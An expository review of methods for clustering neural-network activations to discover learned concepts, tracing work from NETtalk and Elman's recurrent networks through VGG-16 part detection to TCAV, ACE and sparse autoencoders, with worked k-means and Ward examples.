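# Clustering Hidden Representations to Find Learned Concepts, Before and After Sparse Autoencoders

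## Hidden representations, clusters and concepts

Researchers cluster hidden representations to find out what a trained neural network has learned. They run many inputs through the network and record the vectors it computes on the way to its answers. They then use an algorithm to sort the vectors into groups and check which inputs ended up together. If one group holds only pictures of wheels, or only words for family members, the network probably has an internal category for them. Researchers have done this since the late 1980s, first with small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one step at a time), and later with image classifiers and language models. In the 2020s many moved to a related tool, the sparse autoencoder, which describes each vector as a sum of several components instead of as a member of one group.

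Clustering hidden representations aims to list the concepts a trained network has learned, using only the network and some data, without naming the concepts in advance. The main alternative starts with a named concept. For example, someone who suspects that an image classifier has a concept of stripes collects pictures with and without stripes and trains a simple classifier to distinguish the network's internal vectors for the two groups. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of such work on image networks, calls concepts named in advance "predefined" and concepts discovered from the network "mined".

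With predefined concepts, researchers know what a positive result means, but they can only test for the concepts on their list. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) make this criticism of research on language models, where the lists came mostly from linguistics (parts of speech, semantic tags and so on). They argue that such lists give a narrow view of what a model knows and introduce the bias of whoever picks the concepts. Models may also learn things that nobody would think to list. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a small network that had learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

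### What goes into the clustering

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers and outputs another, and the last layer gives the answer, such as a class label or a guess at a missing word. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) splits the network at a chosen layer into a first part h and a remainder g, so that the output for an input x is g(h(x)). The vector a = h(x) is the *activation*, or hidden representation, of x at that layer. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so a clustering algorithm can group activations directly.

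What counts as one input varies. For images, it may be a whole picture or a region cut from one. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. These vectors depend on the surrounding sentence, so the same word gets a different vector each time it occurs. Dalvi and colleagues wanted one vector per word, so they averaged the vectors of the pieces when the model had split a word.

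Reading such a vector one number at a time reveals little. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single units in a network are "polysemantic", meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Clustering therefore compares whole vectors and groups those that lie close together. Closeness matters because g receives only the activation, so if two inputs give almost the same activation, the rest of the network will process both in almost the same way. (This argument is weaker for a language model, where the later layers also use the vectors of neighbouring tokens.) How close two activations must be for this to hold depends on g, which clustering does not take into account.

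"Concept" is the hardest of these words to define. Schwalbe uses it for any notion that natural language can describe. Dalvi and colleagues use it for a group of words that a person finds meaningful, however those words are related. Examples include names of ice-hockey teams, first-person singular verbs, and words that begin with "anti". Fel, Boutin and colleagues think the lack of a formal definition has held the field back because it makes methods hard to compare. Here, a concept is a property or category that a person can recognise in a set of inputs that the network treats alike. The definition refers to both the person and the network because a network may group inputs by a relation that no person can recognise, as Dalvi and colleagues concede, and people have many categories that correspond to nothing in a given network.

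### k-means

The best-known clustering algorithm is k-means. The user chooses a number of clusters, K, and the algorithm tries to divide the points so as to make the total squared distance from each point to the centre of its own cluster as small as possible. The best centre for a given cluster is the mean of its members, the *centroid*. Bock (2008), in *Origins and extensions of the k-means algorithm in cluster analysis*, sets out the procedure as a loop:

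1. Start with K arbitrary centres.
2. Assign every point to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the points that it has just received.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Assigning each point to its nearest centre minimises the total error for those centres, and moving each centre to the mean of its points minimises it for that assignment, so neither step can increase the error. A finite set of points can be divided in only finitely many ways, so the loop eventually stops, though not necessarily at the division with the lowest error.

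The four activations (0,0), (0,2), (10,0) and (10,2) are enough to show both outcomes. They are the corners of a rectangle ten wide and two high. Their mean is (5,1), and each point lies at a squared distance of 26 from it, so the total squared distance is 104. With K = 2 and the centres starting at (0,0) and (10,0), the two left-hand points go to the first centre and the two right-hand points to the second. The centres then move to (0,1) and (10,1), and the next round changes nothing. Every point is now at distance 1 from its centroid, which leaves an error of 4.

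*Explained variance* is the share of the original spread that the centroids account for. Here it is 1 − 4/104, or 96%.

Suppose instead that the centres start at the two left-hand points, (0,0) and (0,2). Then (10,0) is slightly nearer to the first and (10,2) to the second, so the algorithm groups the two bottom points together and the two top points together. The centres move to (5,0) and (5,2) and stay there. The error is 100 and the explained variance is about 4%. Of the six ways to pick two of the four points as starting centres, two lead to this result. The usual remedies are to run the algorithm several times and keep the best result, or to choose starting centres that are far apart. The k-means++ rule favours distant starting centres by drawing each new one with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. On these four points, it reduces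 the chance of the bad start from one in three to about one in fifty.

*Some Methods for Classification and Analysis of Multivariate Observations* (MacQueen, 1967) gave k-means its name and used a rectangle of this sort to show that the method can settle on the wrong split. MacQueen's version took in points one at a time; the loop above is older, and Bock traces it to Steinhaus in 1956. The failure did not trouble MacQueen much, because he did not expect the method to find "some unique, definitive grouping". He wanted reasonably good groups that would help an investigator understand a large body of data, and he advised using them in close interaction with theory and intuition. It is sensible to treat the clusters of a neural network the same way.

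### Ward's method

*Agglomerative clustering* instead starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one is left. This takes n − 1 merges for n points, and the sequence of merges forms a tree. A researcher can cut the tree at any height to get many small clusters or a few large ones, and can also see which clusters are siblings.

Everything depends on what "closest" means for two clusters. Ward's criterion, the one that Dalvi and colleagues used, picks the merge that adds least to the total squared error. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, give the cost of merging clusters a and b, with n_a and n_b members, as

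n_a n_b / (n_a + n_b) × (the squared distance between their centroids).

On the rectangle, merging the two left-hand points adds 1/2 × 4 = 2 to the spread within clusters, while merging the two bottom points would add 1/2 × 100 = 50. So the left-hand and right-hand pairs merge first, in either order, and each merge adds 2. The last merge joins two clusters of two points each, whose centroids are ten apart, and adds 4/4 × 100 = 100. The three increases sum to 104, the total spread, because the total always equals the spread of the cluster centroids around the overall mean (here 100) plus the spread of the points around their centroids (here 4).

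Ward's method does not depend on a choice of starting centres, but it is greedy and never undoes a merge. Murtagh and Legendre describe it as a heuristic, since finding the true optimum is infeasible for all but small datasets. They also warn that software packages use the name "Ward's method" for different algorithms. Some functions expect squared distances as input, and a user who supplies plain distances can get a very different tree. The standard implementation also needs a lot of memory because it stores a distance for every pair of points. Dalvi and colleagues estimate that this takes about 400 gigabytes for 200,000 vectors. K-means does not need to store these pairwise distances.

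Neither algorithm determines how many clusters there are. Explained variance alone can't settle the number, because under the best clustering it can only rise as clusters are added. On the rectangle, it goes from 0% with one cluster to 96% with two, 98% with three and 100% with four. The jump in merge cost from 2 to 100 does suggest stopping at two clusters, but real activations seldom show such a clear jump. Dalvi and colleagues tried two standard methods, looking for a bend in the error curve and comparing each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, and found neither reliable. They set K to 1,000 by trial, to avoid both huge clusters and many tiny ones.

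### Clusters as codes

MacQueen arrived at k-means through a communication problem. One person observes a point and can send another person only one of k messages. The receiver replaces the point with a stand-in assigned to that message, and the loss is the squared distance between the two. The best stand-in is the centroid of the points that share the message. In this framing, a cluster label is a very short description of an activation, and one can ask how much a slightly longer description would reduce the loss.

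A single formula covers both. Stack the n activations as the rows of a matrix A. Collect k vectors of the same length, the *atoms*, as the columns of a matrix D, the *dictionary*. Give every activation a row of k weights, its *code*, in a matrix Z. Then

A ≈ Z D^T

says that each activation is roughly a weighted sum of atoms, with the weights in its code. (D^T is D turned on its side, so that the atoms become rows.) The task is to choose Z and D so that the squared differences between the two sides add up to as little as possible. For k-means the atoms are the centroids and every code is *one-hot*: a single 1, and zeros elsewhere. A sparse dictionary relaxes that rule and lets each code have several non-zero weights, though only a few out of many. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary, with one layer that computes the codes from the activations and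 a second that rebuilds the activations from the codes.

The letters come from *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025). The 2023 paper by Fel, Boutin and colleagues had already put the main concept-extraction methods for images into this form. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) goes further and claims that the unsupervised methods "only differ in their constraints". The identity for k-means is much older than these papers. Bock mentions that psychometricians write the k-means criterion this way, with a table of zeros and ones for the memberships.

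The rectangle shows what the constraint costs. The table below rebuilds the four activations twice, each time from two atoms.

| Activation | One-hot code, atoms (0,1) and (10,1) | Rebuilt as | Unrestricted code, atoms (10,0) and (0,2) | Rebuilt as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1, 0 | (0,1) | 0, 0 | (0,0) |
| (0,2) | 1, 0 | (0,1) | 0, 1 | (0,2) |
| (10,0) | 0, 1 | (10,1) | 1, 0 | (10,0) |
| (10,2) | 0, 1 | (10,1) | 1, 1 | (10,2) |

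The second dictionary has one atom for "right" and one for "high", and the top right-hand corner uses both. It reconstructs every point exactly, whereas k-means would need four clusters to do the same. The comparison is a bit unfair to k-means, because a rectangle is the shape that two independent yes-or-no properties produce, and a code that may use both of its two atoms is hardly sparse. K-means would work very well on activations that fell into a few tight, unrelated clumps.

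Fel, Boutin and colleagues describe the trade-off similarly. A one-hot code assigns each activation a single concept, so it can't express combinations. In return, they say, the rebuilt activation is always a centroid and therefore stays within the range of what the network produces. Being a centroid doesn't seem to me enough to guarantee that in general, or at least not unless the clusters are tight. When k-means gets stuck on the rectangle, its centroids are (5,0) and (5,2), and no activation is near either.

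### From cluster to concept

A cluster is only a candidate for a concept. Dalvi and colleagues also use the word "candidate", and call a cluster a concept only once human annotators have found a linguistic meaning in it. Sharkey and colleagues make a similar point about interpretability in general. Researchers first break a network's activity into parts, then describe what each part does, and the description remains a hypothesis until somebody has tested it. Getting from a cluster to a claim about the network takes three further steps.

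To interpret a cluster, a person has to read its members in context and look for what they share. Sometimes they share nothing that a person can see. Naming the cluster is also hard, because its members usually share several properties at once. Dalvi and colleagues show a cluster of words that end in "-est", nearly all of them superlative adjectives. They give it both labels, which leaves open whether the words were grouped by spelling or by grammar.

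The remaining step is to show that the network uses the distinction, and reading the clusters cannot show this. In the rectangle example, g, the part of the network after the chosen layer, might ignore the first coordinate and pass on only the second. The left and right clusters would still explain 96% of the variance and be easy to read and name, but they would have no effect on the output, which would depend entirely on the 4% that the clustering discarded. One can find this out only by intervening, which means replacing the activation (0,0) with (10,0), running the rest of the network, and checking that the output stays the same.

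## First clusterings of hidden layers, 1987–2018

Researchers started clustering hidden layers almost as soon as they could train them. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described back-propagation, which adjusts a network's internal weights step by step to reduce its errors. Until then, most networks had been small enough that a researcher could look at each hidden unit and work out what it did. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, pointed out that this no longer worked with hundreds of hidden units and tens of thousands of weights, so he used statistical tools, including cluster analysis.

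### Letters and sounds

Rosenberg studied NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English without any programmed pronunciation rules. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) describe its design in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*. The network receives seven letters at a time and outputs the sound of the middle one, using the other six as context. Each letter position has 29 input units, one per letter plus three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These connect to 80 hidden units, which connect to 26 output units. The version that Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed got 95% of the sounds right on the 1,000 most common English words.

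About a fifth of the hidden units were strongly active for any given input. One responded only to vowels, but most helped represent several regularities at once, so the authors compared whole vectors of hidden activations. They averaged the vectors for each pairing of a letter with a sound in the training words (the "c" of "cat" and the "c" of "icy" are two pairings), which gave 79 points in 80 dimensions. They then clustered these points agglomeratively, measuring the distance between two clusters by their two farthest members. The top split in the tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Below it, the vowels grouped mainly by letter and the consonants more by similarity of sound.

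Sejnowski and Rosenberg then repeated the analysis on three networks that started from different random weights. They found completely different final weights and no units that did the same job in different networks, but the trees agreed except in details. This is still a good argument for clustering whole vectors rather than studying single units.

The training targets would push vowels and consonants apart anyway, which makes the split between them less of a discovery. The output units coded each sound by how a speaker produces it, and some of them, such as the units for vowel height, hardly apply to consonants. Rosenberg instead gave each sound its own output unit, so that the targets no longer contained any information about which sounds are alike. He trained this network on about 16,000 dictionary words, and it got 90% of the sounds right in 1,000 new words. When he averaged the hidden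 vectors for each of 48 sounds and clustered the averages, vowels and consonants separated again, with two exceptions.

The lower branches differed from those of the earlier tree, which had grouped vowels by letter and consonants by sound. Now the vowels were grouped by tongue position, first front or back and then high or low, and the consonants by their usual letter, so that the sounds "t" can stand for were grouped together. The two analyses used different output codes, averaged over different things and measured distance differently, so it is hard to say what caused the change. This difference is a reason to trust the top of such a tree more than its lower branches.

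### Predicting the next word

NETtalk's training examples were labeled with the correct pronunciation. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) instead trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in an unlabeled stream of words. After each word, the network copied its hidden layer into a set of context units, which fed back into the hidden layer along with the next word. The hidden vector therefore depended on both the current word and the words before it.

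Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from templates such as "human noun, verb of eating, food noun", using a vocabulary of 29 words. He coded each word as a 31-bit string with a different single bit switched on, so that all the words were equally unlike each other and the codes gave no clue to grammar or meaning. He then joined the sentences into an unbroken stream of 27,354 words and trained the network, which had 150 hidden units, to predict each next word over six passes through the stream. It could not predict the next word exactly, because several words could usually follow, but its outputs came close to the true frequencies of the possible next words.

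He then froze the weights, ran the stream through again and saved the hidden vector at every word. He averaged the vectors for each word and clustered the resulting 29 averages into a tree. It had two main branches, one with all the verbs and the other with all the nouns. The verbs divided by whether they always, sometimes or never take a direct object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns divided into humans and animals, and the animals into large ones ("lion", "dragon", "monster") and small ones ("mouse", "cat", "dog"). Among the inanimate nouns, foods formed one group and breakable things another.

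The training data did not label any of these categories. They helped with the task because "man" and "woman", for example, precede the same verbs, so a network that puts both in nearly the same state can make nearly the same prediction after either. Elman stressed that the network had no access to what the words refer to, and he repeated Jay McClelland's comparison of the task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

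To show how much the vectors depended on context, Elman invented a word, "zog", with a bit pattern the network had never received. He replaced "man" with "zog" throughout a new set of sentences and ran them through the network. In the new tree, "zog" took the position "man" had held. Because the network was frozen during this test, that position came from the words before "zog".

This points to a problem that Tony Plate raised with Elman, who reports it in a footnote. Each hidden vector combines a contribution from the current word with one from the preceding words. Words of the same category tend to have the same predecessors, so their vectors, averaged over all contexts, will share the second contribution and look alike. This could happen even in a network that had learned nothing. The "zog" test has the same weakness, because "zog" was given the same predecessors as "man".

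Elman responded by clustering all the individual vectors without averaging them. He reports that the tree kept the same shape and that no occurrence of any word fell in another word's branch. Within the branch for "boy", occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, as did those at the end, and the branch for "girl" had a similar layout. These results are reassuring, but the paper does not include the most direct check, which would have been to cluster the vectors of an untrained network as well.

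### How much of the structure was in the data

Even a tree that is not an artefact of averaging may reflect the training data more than the network. Rosenberg wondered why a network given no information about tongues would arrange vowels by tongue position, so he counted how often each of ten vowels is spelled with each letter in the dictionary. English spells similar vowels in similar ways, and from the counts alone he could recover the vowels' front-to-back position almost as well as from the hidden vectors (a correlation of 0.95 with the textbook values, against 0.96). The counts predicted height less well (0.79 against 0.96), and he suggested that predicting height may require information from several letters.

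Chater and Conkey (1992) checked Elman's result in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their own network, the same size as Elman's, separated nouns from verbs rather poorly. The clusters improved when they averaged the hidden vectors by the word to be predicted instead of the word just read. Then, without using the network, they computed the probability of every possible next word after each word directly from the sentences. Clustering these lists of probabilities produced a tree very similar to the one from their network's hidden vectors averaged by the word just read.

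Chater and Conkey partly read this as a success, because the network had picked up the relevant statistic. But one could have found the word classes in that small language without training a network. Clustering is informative about a network only if it finds something that a similar analysis of the inputs would not, or if there is independent evidence that the network uses the categories.

When a network is trained on an artificial grammar, the clusters of its hidden vectors can be checked against the grammar's known structure. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained Elman networks on strings of letters from a grammar in which each string traces a path through a few nodes. The clusters corresponded to the nodes, and each cluster divided further according to the path that had led to the node. In a 1991 follow-up,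 the same researchers reported that the hidden patterns come to match the nodes when the network has as few hidden units as the task allows. They also found that a network can recognise the grammar's strings perfectly without such a match, so a lack of clusters for the nodes does not show that the network failed to learn the grammar.

There was even less evidence that the output depends on the clusters. Rosenberg came closest to providing it when he tabulated the network's errors, reasoning that it should confuse two vowels more often if it represents them by similar vectors. The network mostly mistook vowels for other vowels, consonants for other consonants, and front vowels for other front vowels. But it made so few errors that the correlations with tongue position (0.87 for place and 0.85 for height) narrowly missed statistical significance, and this evidence was still only correlational.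 Sejnowski and Rosenberg did intervene on NETtalk by adding random noise to its weights, and performance declined gradually. But they did not move a hidden vector along the line between vowels and consonants to see whether the pronunciation changed.

### Parts of vehicles

By the 2010s, the networks of most interest were image classifiers. A convolutional network applies the same detectors, called *filters*, at every position of an image. Each layer outputs a grid of vectors, where each vector corresponds to a patch of the image and contains one number per filter. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* that such a network represents the parts of an object, such as wheels and windows, by patterns across many filters rather than by single filters. If so, clustering the vectors should find the parts.

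They took VGG-16, a standard classifier trained to name the object in a photograph, and gave it pictures of one kind of vehicle at a time: cars, aeroplanes, bicycles, motorbikes, buses or trains. They scaled each vector to length one, ignored its position in the grid, and ran k-means with k-means++ starts. K was initially the number of filters in the layer, but merging similar clusters left between 176 (for cars) and 257 (for motorbikes). They called the clusters "visual concepts". By their rough count, the image patches looked alike in about 70% of clusters, compared with about 30% of single filters.

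Looking at patches is subjective, so Wang and colleagues also turned each cluster into a detector. It detected a part wherever a patch's vector lay close enough to the cluster's centroid, and the detection was correct if the patch lay close enough to a part that a person had marked. They scored the detectors by average precision, which is 1 for a detector that finds every instance of a part before it produces a false alarm. On seven labelled points of cars, the best cluster for each part averaged 0.45, compared with 0.38 for the best single filter and 0.58 for a classifier trained on the labels. The best clusters' scores ranged from 0.92 for wheels to 0.18 for the side of the car.

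Picking the best cluster for each part inflates the method's scores, but the single filters had the same advantage, and there were more of them to pick from. Increasing the number of clusters from 64 to 512 raised the average for cars only moderately, from 0.40 to 0.48. The choice of layer determined the size of the parts found. A deeper layer, whose vectors cover larger patches, did better on windscreens and worse on wheels.

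The labelled points covered only a small part of each vehicle and left most clusters unexplained. Wang and colleagues therefore had people mark parts densely on roughly 10,000 images, with 35 kinds of part for cars alone. Clusters beat single filters by a wider margin on these labels, scoring 0.53 against 0.36 for cars, though a single filter did better on two of the nine bus parts. There were still at least four times as many clusters as parts. Many clusters responded to two or three parts that look alike, such as side windows and front windows. Others responded to background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes or the tracks under trains, and a few had no obvious meaning.

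This result was firmer than a tree that a researcher interprets by eye, because the labels came from people who had no part in the clustering. It also concerned a network that had learned only to name whole objects. But wheels look alike before any network processes them, and Wang and colleagues did not report the result of clustering the raw patches, the counterpart of Rosenberg's count of spellings. They also did not test whether VGG-16 uses its wheel cluster to recognise cars, or whether it relies on the sky to recognise aeroplanes, as a classifier might well do. The detection scores don't show whether it does either.

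### Testing for labelled concepts

The best-known work of the next few years started from labels instead. In network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, researchers take images in which people have marked where each concept occurs and look for single filters that respond in those places. According to Schwalbe, the concepts included scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. The result is a list of named filters, which is easy to read and to compare between networks.

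Network dissection examined one filter at a time, although Wang and colleagues had already given evidence that object parts are represented across many filters. Two methods from 2018 instead tied each concept to a vector, in effect a weighted combination of filters. Net2Vec, by Fong and Vedaldi, can also locate the concept within the image. TCAV, by Kim and colleagues, measures how sensitive the network's later layers are to a change along the vector, which the clustering studies had not measured.

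All three methods need labelled examples of every concept they test, and these take a lot of work to produce. Wang and colleagues' dense part labels covered only six kinds of vehicle but took about six times as much marking as the existing labels. A list of train parts would also have missed the railway tracks, which the clustering found only because it did not start from a list. Schwalbe dates the first unsupervised work on concepts spread over many filters to 2019, although the visual concepts of 2015 already fit that description.

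## Automated Concept-based Explanations (ACE), 2019

Automated Concept-based Explanations (ACE) combines clustering with TCAV, so researchers can measure whether a network uses a concept without first naming it and collecting examples. It cuts photographs of one class, such as "zebra" or "police van", into pieces, clusters the pieces by their activations, and scores each cluster with TCAV. The result is a list of clusters ranked by how much they matter to the network's prediction.

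Ghorbani, Kim and Wexler first described the method, which they called DTCAV, in *Automating interpretability* (2019). Later that year, they and James Zou presented a revised paper, *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The method is essentially the same in both papers, but the revised one adds an experiment with human participants and reports some results differently.

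The revised version of *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) sets three requirements for a concept. It should be meaningful, so that a person can make sense of an example on its own; coherent, so that its examples look alike and differ from those of other concepts; and important, so that the network needs it to recognise the class. A NeurIPS reviewer called the requirements "ill-defined". For instance, "car" is a meaningful concept, but cars can look very different from each other, so it is unclear whether "car" would count as coherent. The objection is fair, but the experiments define the requirements more precisely than the wording does.

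### How TCAV scores a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) defines a concept by a set of examples. To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" class, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier, which separates the two groups of activations with a flat boundary. The *concept activation vector*, v, is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the activations from the striped pictures.

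The next step is to measure what happens to the output when an activation moves in that direction. As before, h is the part of the network up to the chosen layer and g is the rest. Let g_k(a) be the score that g gives to class k when it receives the activation a. For an image x, the sensitivity of class k to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [g_k(h(x) + εv) − g_k(h(x))] / ε = ∇g_k(h(x)) · v.

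The middle expression is the change in the zebra score when the activation of a zebra photograph moves a tiny step towards "striped", divided by the size of the step. The right-hand side is a quick way to compute the same number. The gradient ∇g_k lists how fast the score changes with each number in the activation, and the dot product with v combines these rates into one. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. A score of 0.91 for stripes means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 91% of the zebra photographs.

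TCAV can detect that a network doesn't use a split between clusters. In the rectangle example, g passed on only the second coordinate. If g_k returns that coordinate, its gradient is (0,1) at every point. The sensitivity at all four points is then 1 for the "high" vector, (0,1), and 0 for the "right" vector, (1,0).

But the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so in this case a small tilt in the vector can change it completely. If the random pictures tilt the vector for "right" slightly upwards, to (0.995, 0.1), the sensitivity becomes 0.1 at every point and the TCAV score is 1. A slight tilt downwards gives a score of 0. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector many times, typically 500, with different random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Upward and downward tilts would be about equally common here, so the average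 would stay near 0.5 and the researcher would discard the concept. In one layer of a real network, the test removed vectors for "dotted" that had received high scores for zebras.

Even with the test, a TCAV score measures only how consistently a concept pushes the prediction in one direction. If the vector for "right" tilted upwards every time, even slightly, the score would be 1 and highly significant. Two concepts with the same score may therefore have very different effects. Kim and colleagues point out that one could also take the size of the sensitivities into account.

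Concept vectors also vary with the random pictures used to compute them. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under mild assumptions that when the vectors come from logistic regression, a common linear classifier, their variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. But the TCAV score may not stabilize in the same way, because a tiny change in the vector can still flip the sign of an image's sensitivity when it is near zero. To get stable scores, they recommend averaging over several runs instead of using one very large set of random pictures. For ACE, Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019), in *ACE*, the notes to their released code, recommend more than 20 random sets per concept.

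Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each image, such as "cab" at the bottom of a picture of a cab. They trained four networks on versions of the dataset that differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, so they measured its accuracy on images without captions to find out which it used. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, they generally relied more on the picture when the captions were less reliable. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns. By contrast, 50 people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a prediction, identified the more important of the two concepts only 52% of the time,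 where guessing would give 50%.

This is decent evidence for TCAV, though it covers few classes, and the experimenters knew which two concepts to test. Kim and colleagues also got plausible results from small sets of examples. Using 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, they found that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier work, in which images of dumbbells generated from a network showed arms holding them. ACE depends on TCAV working with few examples, because its clusters are small.

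### From photographs to clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. They picked 100 classes at random and treated each separately:

1. Take 50 training photographs of the class.
2. Cut each photograph into segments three times, aiming for 15, 50 and 80 segments, and drop near-duplicates.
3. Enlarge each segment to the size of a full photograph and fill the empty space around it with grey.
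4. Run each enlarged segment through the network and record its activation at a late layer called "mixed_8".
5. Divide the activations into 25 clusters with k-means, remove outliers, and discard clusters that don't represent the class well enough.
6. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using new photographs of the class.

The segments come from SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Cutting at three resolutions lets ACE find small things, such as a patch of texture, and larger ones, such as a face. It also produces overlapping segments, so Ghorbani and colleagues measure how much of two segments' combined area is shared and remove duplicates. Enlarging the segments in step 3 helps the network treat the same thing alike at different sizes. In one example, two car windows ended up in the same cluster although one was twice as large.

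The three cuts give up to 145 segments per photograph, or 7,250 per class, which would average 290 per cluster if duplicates were kept. Many of these segments are bits of background unlike any other segment, so ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each centroid. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried affinity propagation and DBSCAN, two clustering algorithms that don't need the number of clusters in advance. Affinity propagation usually gave between 30 and 70 clusters, which they then had to merge. K-means followed by this trimming worked best, though they give no measurements for the comparison.

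A cluster must also pass one of three rules, which the appendix illustrates with basketball:

| Share of the 50 photographs in which the cluster appears | Minimum size of the cluster | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | None | The ball, usually one per picture |
| 25% to 50% | More than 40 segments | Hands |
| More than 10% | More than 80 segments | The crowd, which fills a large area when it appears |

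These sizes must refer to clusters before trimming, since no cluster has more than 40 members afterwards. The rules are meant to remove content that appears by chance, such as a human face in a single zebra photograph. The thresholds and the choice of 25 clusters are rules of thumb. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), for example, used 10 clusters per class by default when it ran ACE on another classifier, GoogleNet.

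The main restriction of k-means is that it puts each item in only one cluster. ACE partly avoids this by cutting photographs into segments and clustering the segments, so it can describe a photograph as a combination of concepts, such as a ball, a jersey and a wooden floor. The restriction still applies to each segment. A segment that shows a red jersey with white lettering must go into a single cluster, whether that cluster contains red things, jerseys or lettering. One of the NeurIPS reviewers noted that the paper was "clearly linked to dictionary learning", the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

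Because ACE works class by class, it may find "snow" once among huskies and again among wolves without connecting the two. Huang and colleagues ran into this problem when they extracted 1,211 concepts from 143 ImageNet classes. They then clustered the concepts so that a user could see, for example, that white wolves and Samoyed dogs shared a concept of white fur.

A more basic difficulty is that ACE clusters activations the network would not normally compute. Wang and colleagues' vectors for wheels came from whole photographs, so they were part of how the network processed a car. ACE instead records the network's response to an enlarged wheel on a grey background. It assumes, perhaps correctly, that this response is much like the response to a wheel on a car. The grey could also affect the TCAV scores. According to the notes to the code, ACE trains each concept vector against whole photographs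 picked at random, so the linear classifier might partly use the grey areas to tell the concept's images from the random photographs.

### What people saw in the clusters

To test coherency, Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 people an intruder test, in which each question showed six images and the participant had to pick the one that did not belong. After four practice questions, participants answered 15 questions based on concepts that ACE had discovered and 15 based on concepts from Broden, the hand-labelled dataset that Bau and colleagues had built for network dissection. Participants averaged 14.9 correct answers out of 15 (99%) on the ACE questions and 14.6 (97%) on the hand-labelled ones, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

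Both scores are so close to the maximum that the difference between them, about a third of a question, is weak evidence about which concepts were more coherent. The result does show that ACE's clusters are visually coherent after trimming to their 40 most typical segments. An intruder would probably be harder to spot among segments from the edge of a cluster. The test also can't separate what the network contributed from what was already in the pixels. Patches of blue sky look alike to people, for example, but a method that grouped segments by average colour might find them too.

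The revised paper tested meaningfulness by showing 30 participants two sets of segments, one from a discovered concept and one picked at random, and asking which was more meaningful. They chose the concept 95.6% of the time. Random segments usually have nothing in common, so this shows only that the clusters are better than no clustering at all.

The participants also had to describe the set they had chosen in one word, a harder task. On average, 56% of them used the most common word (the figure's caption gives 55%), and the two most common words made up 77% of all descriptions. One reviewer was unsure what the 77% meant across the whole experiment and suggested measuring how similar the descriptions were. Some disagreement is harmless, since two people may call the same patches "wheel" and "tyre". But people could also have seen different things in the cluster, for example if one named the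 segments' colour and another their texture. The percentages do not distinguish these cases, so they are weaker evidence for a shared meaning than the intruder test is for visual similarity.

### Adding, removing and stitching concepts

Two further experiments tested whether the concepts with high TCAV scores affect the network's predictions. Both altered the images, which most earlier clustering studies had not done.

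In one experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues segmented a set of test images and assigned each segment to the nearest concept in activation space. They then rebuilt each image from a blank one, adding segments concept by concept in order of TCAV score. In the first version of the paper, the five highest-scoring concepts were enough for the network to reach about 90% of its original accuracy, while the five lowest-scoring concepts gave about 20%. The reverse experiment started with complete images and removed concepts. Without the five highest-scoring concepts, the network misclassified more than 60% of the images it had previously classified correctly (about 70% according to the figure's caption). Removing the five lowest-scoring concepts made little difference, and removing concepts in random order had an intermediate effect.

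The curve for adding concepts tests whether they are sufficient for the prediction, and the curve for removing them tests whether they are necessary. Since the order came from TCAV and random orders did worse, the experiment also supports using TCAV to rank the clusters. It is less clear why the top concepts have such a large effect. The curves count concepts, not pixels, and removing a concept that covers half of the image will usually hurt the prediction more than removing one that covers a corner, whatever the concepts depict. Images with holes are also unlike the training data, so the holes themselves may cause some of the errors. Kumar (2026), in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations*, argues more generally that tests based on deletion do not properly measure how faithful an explanation is to the network.

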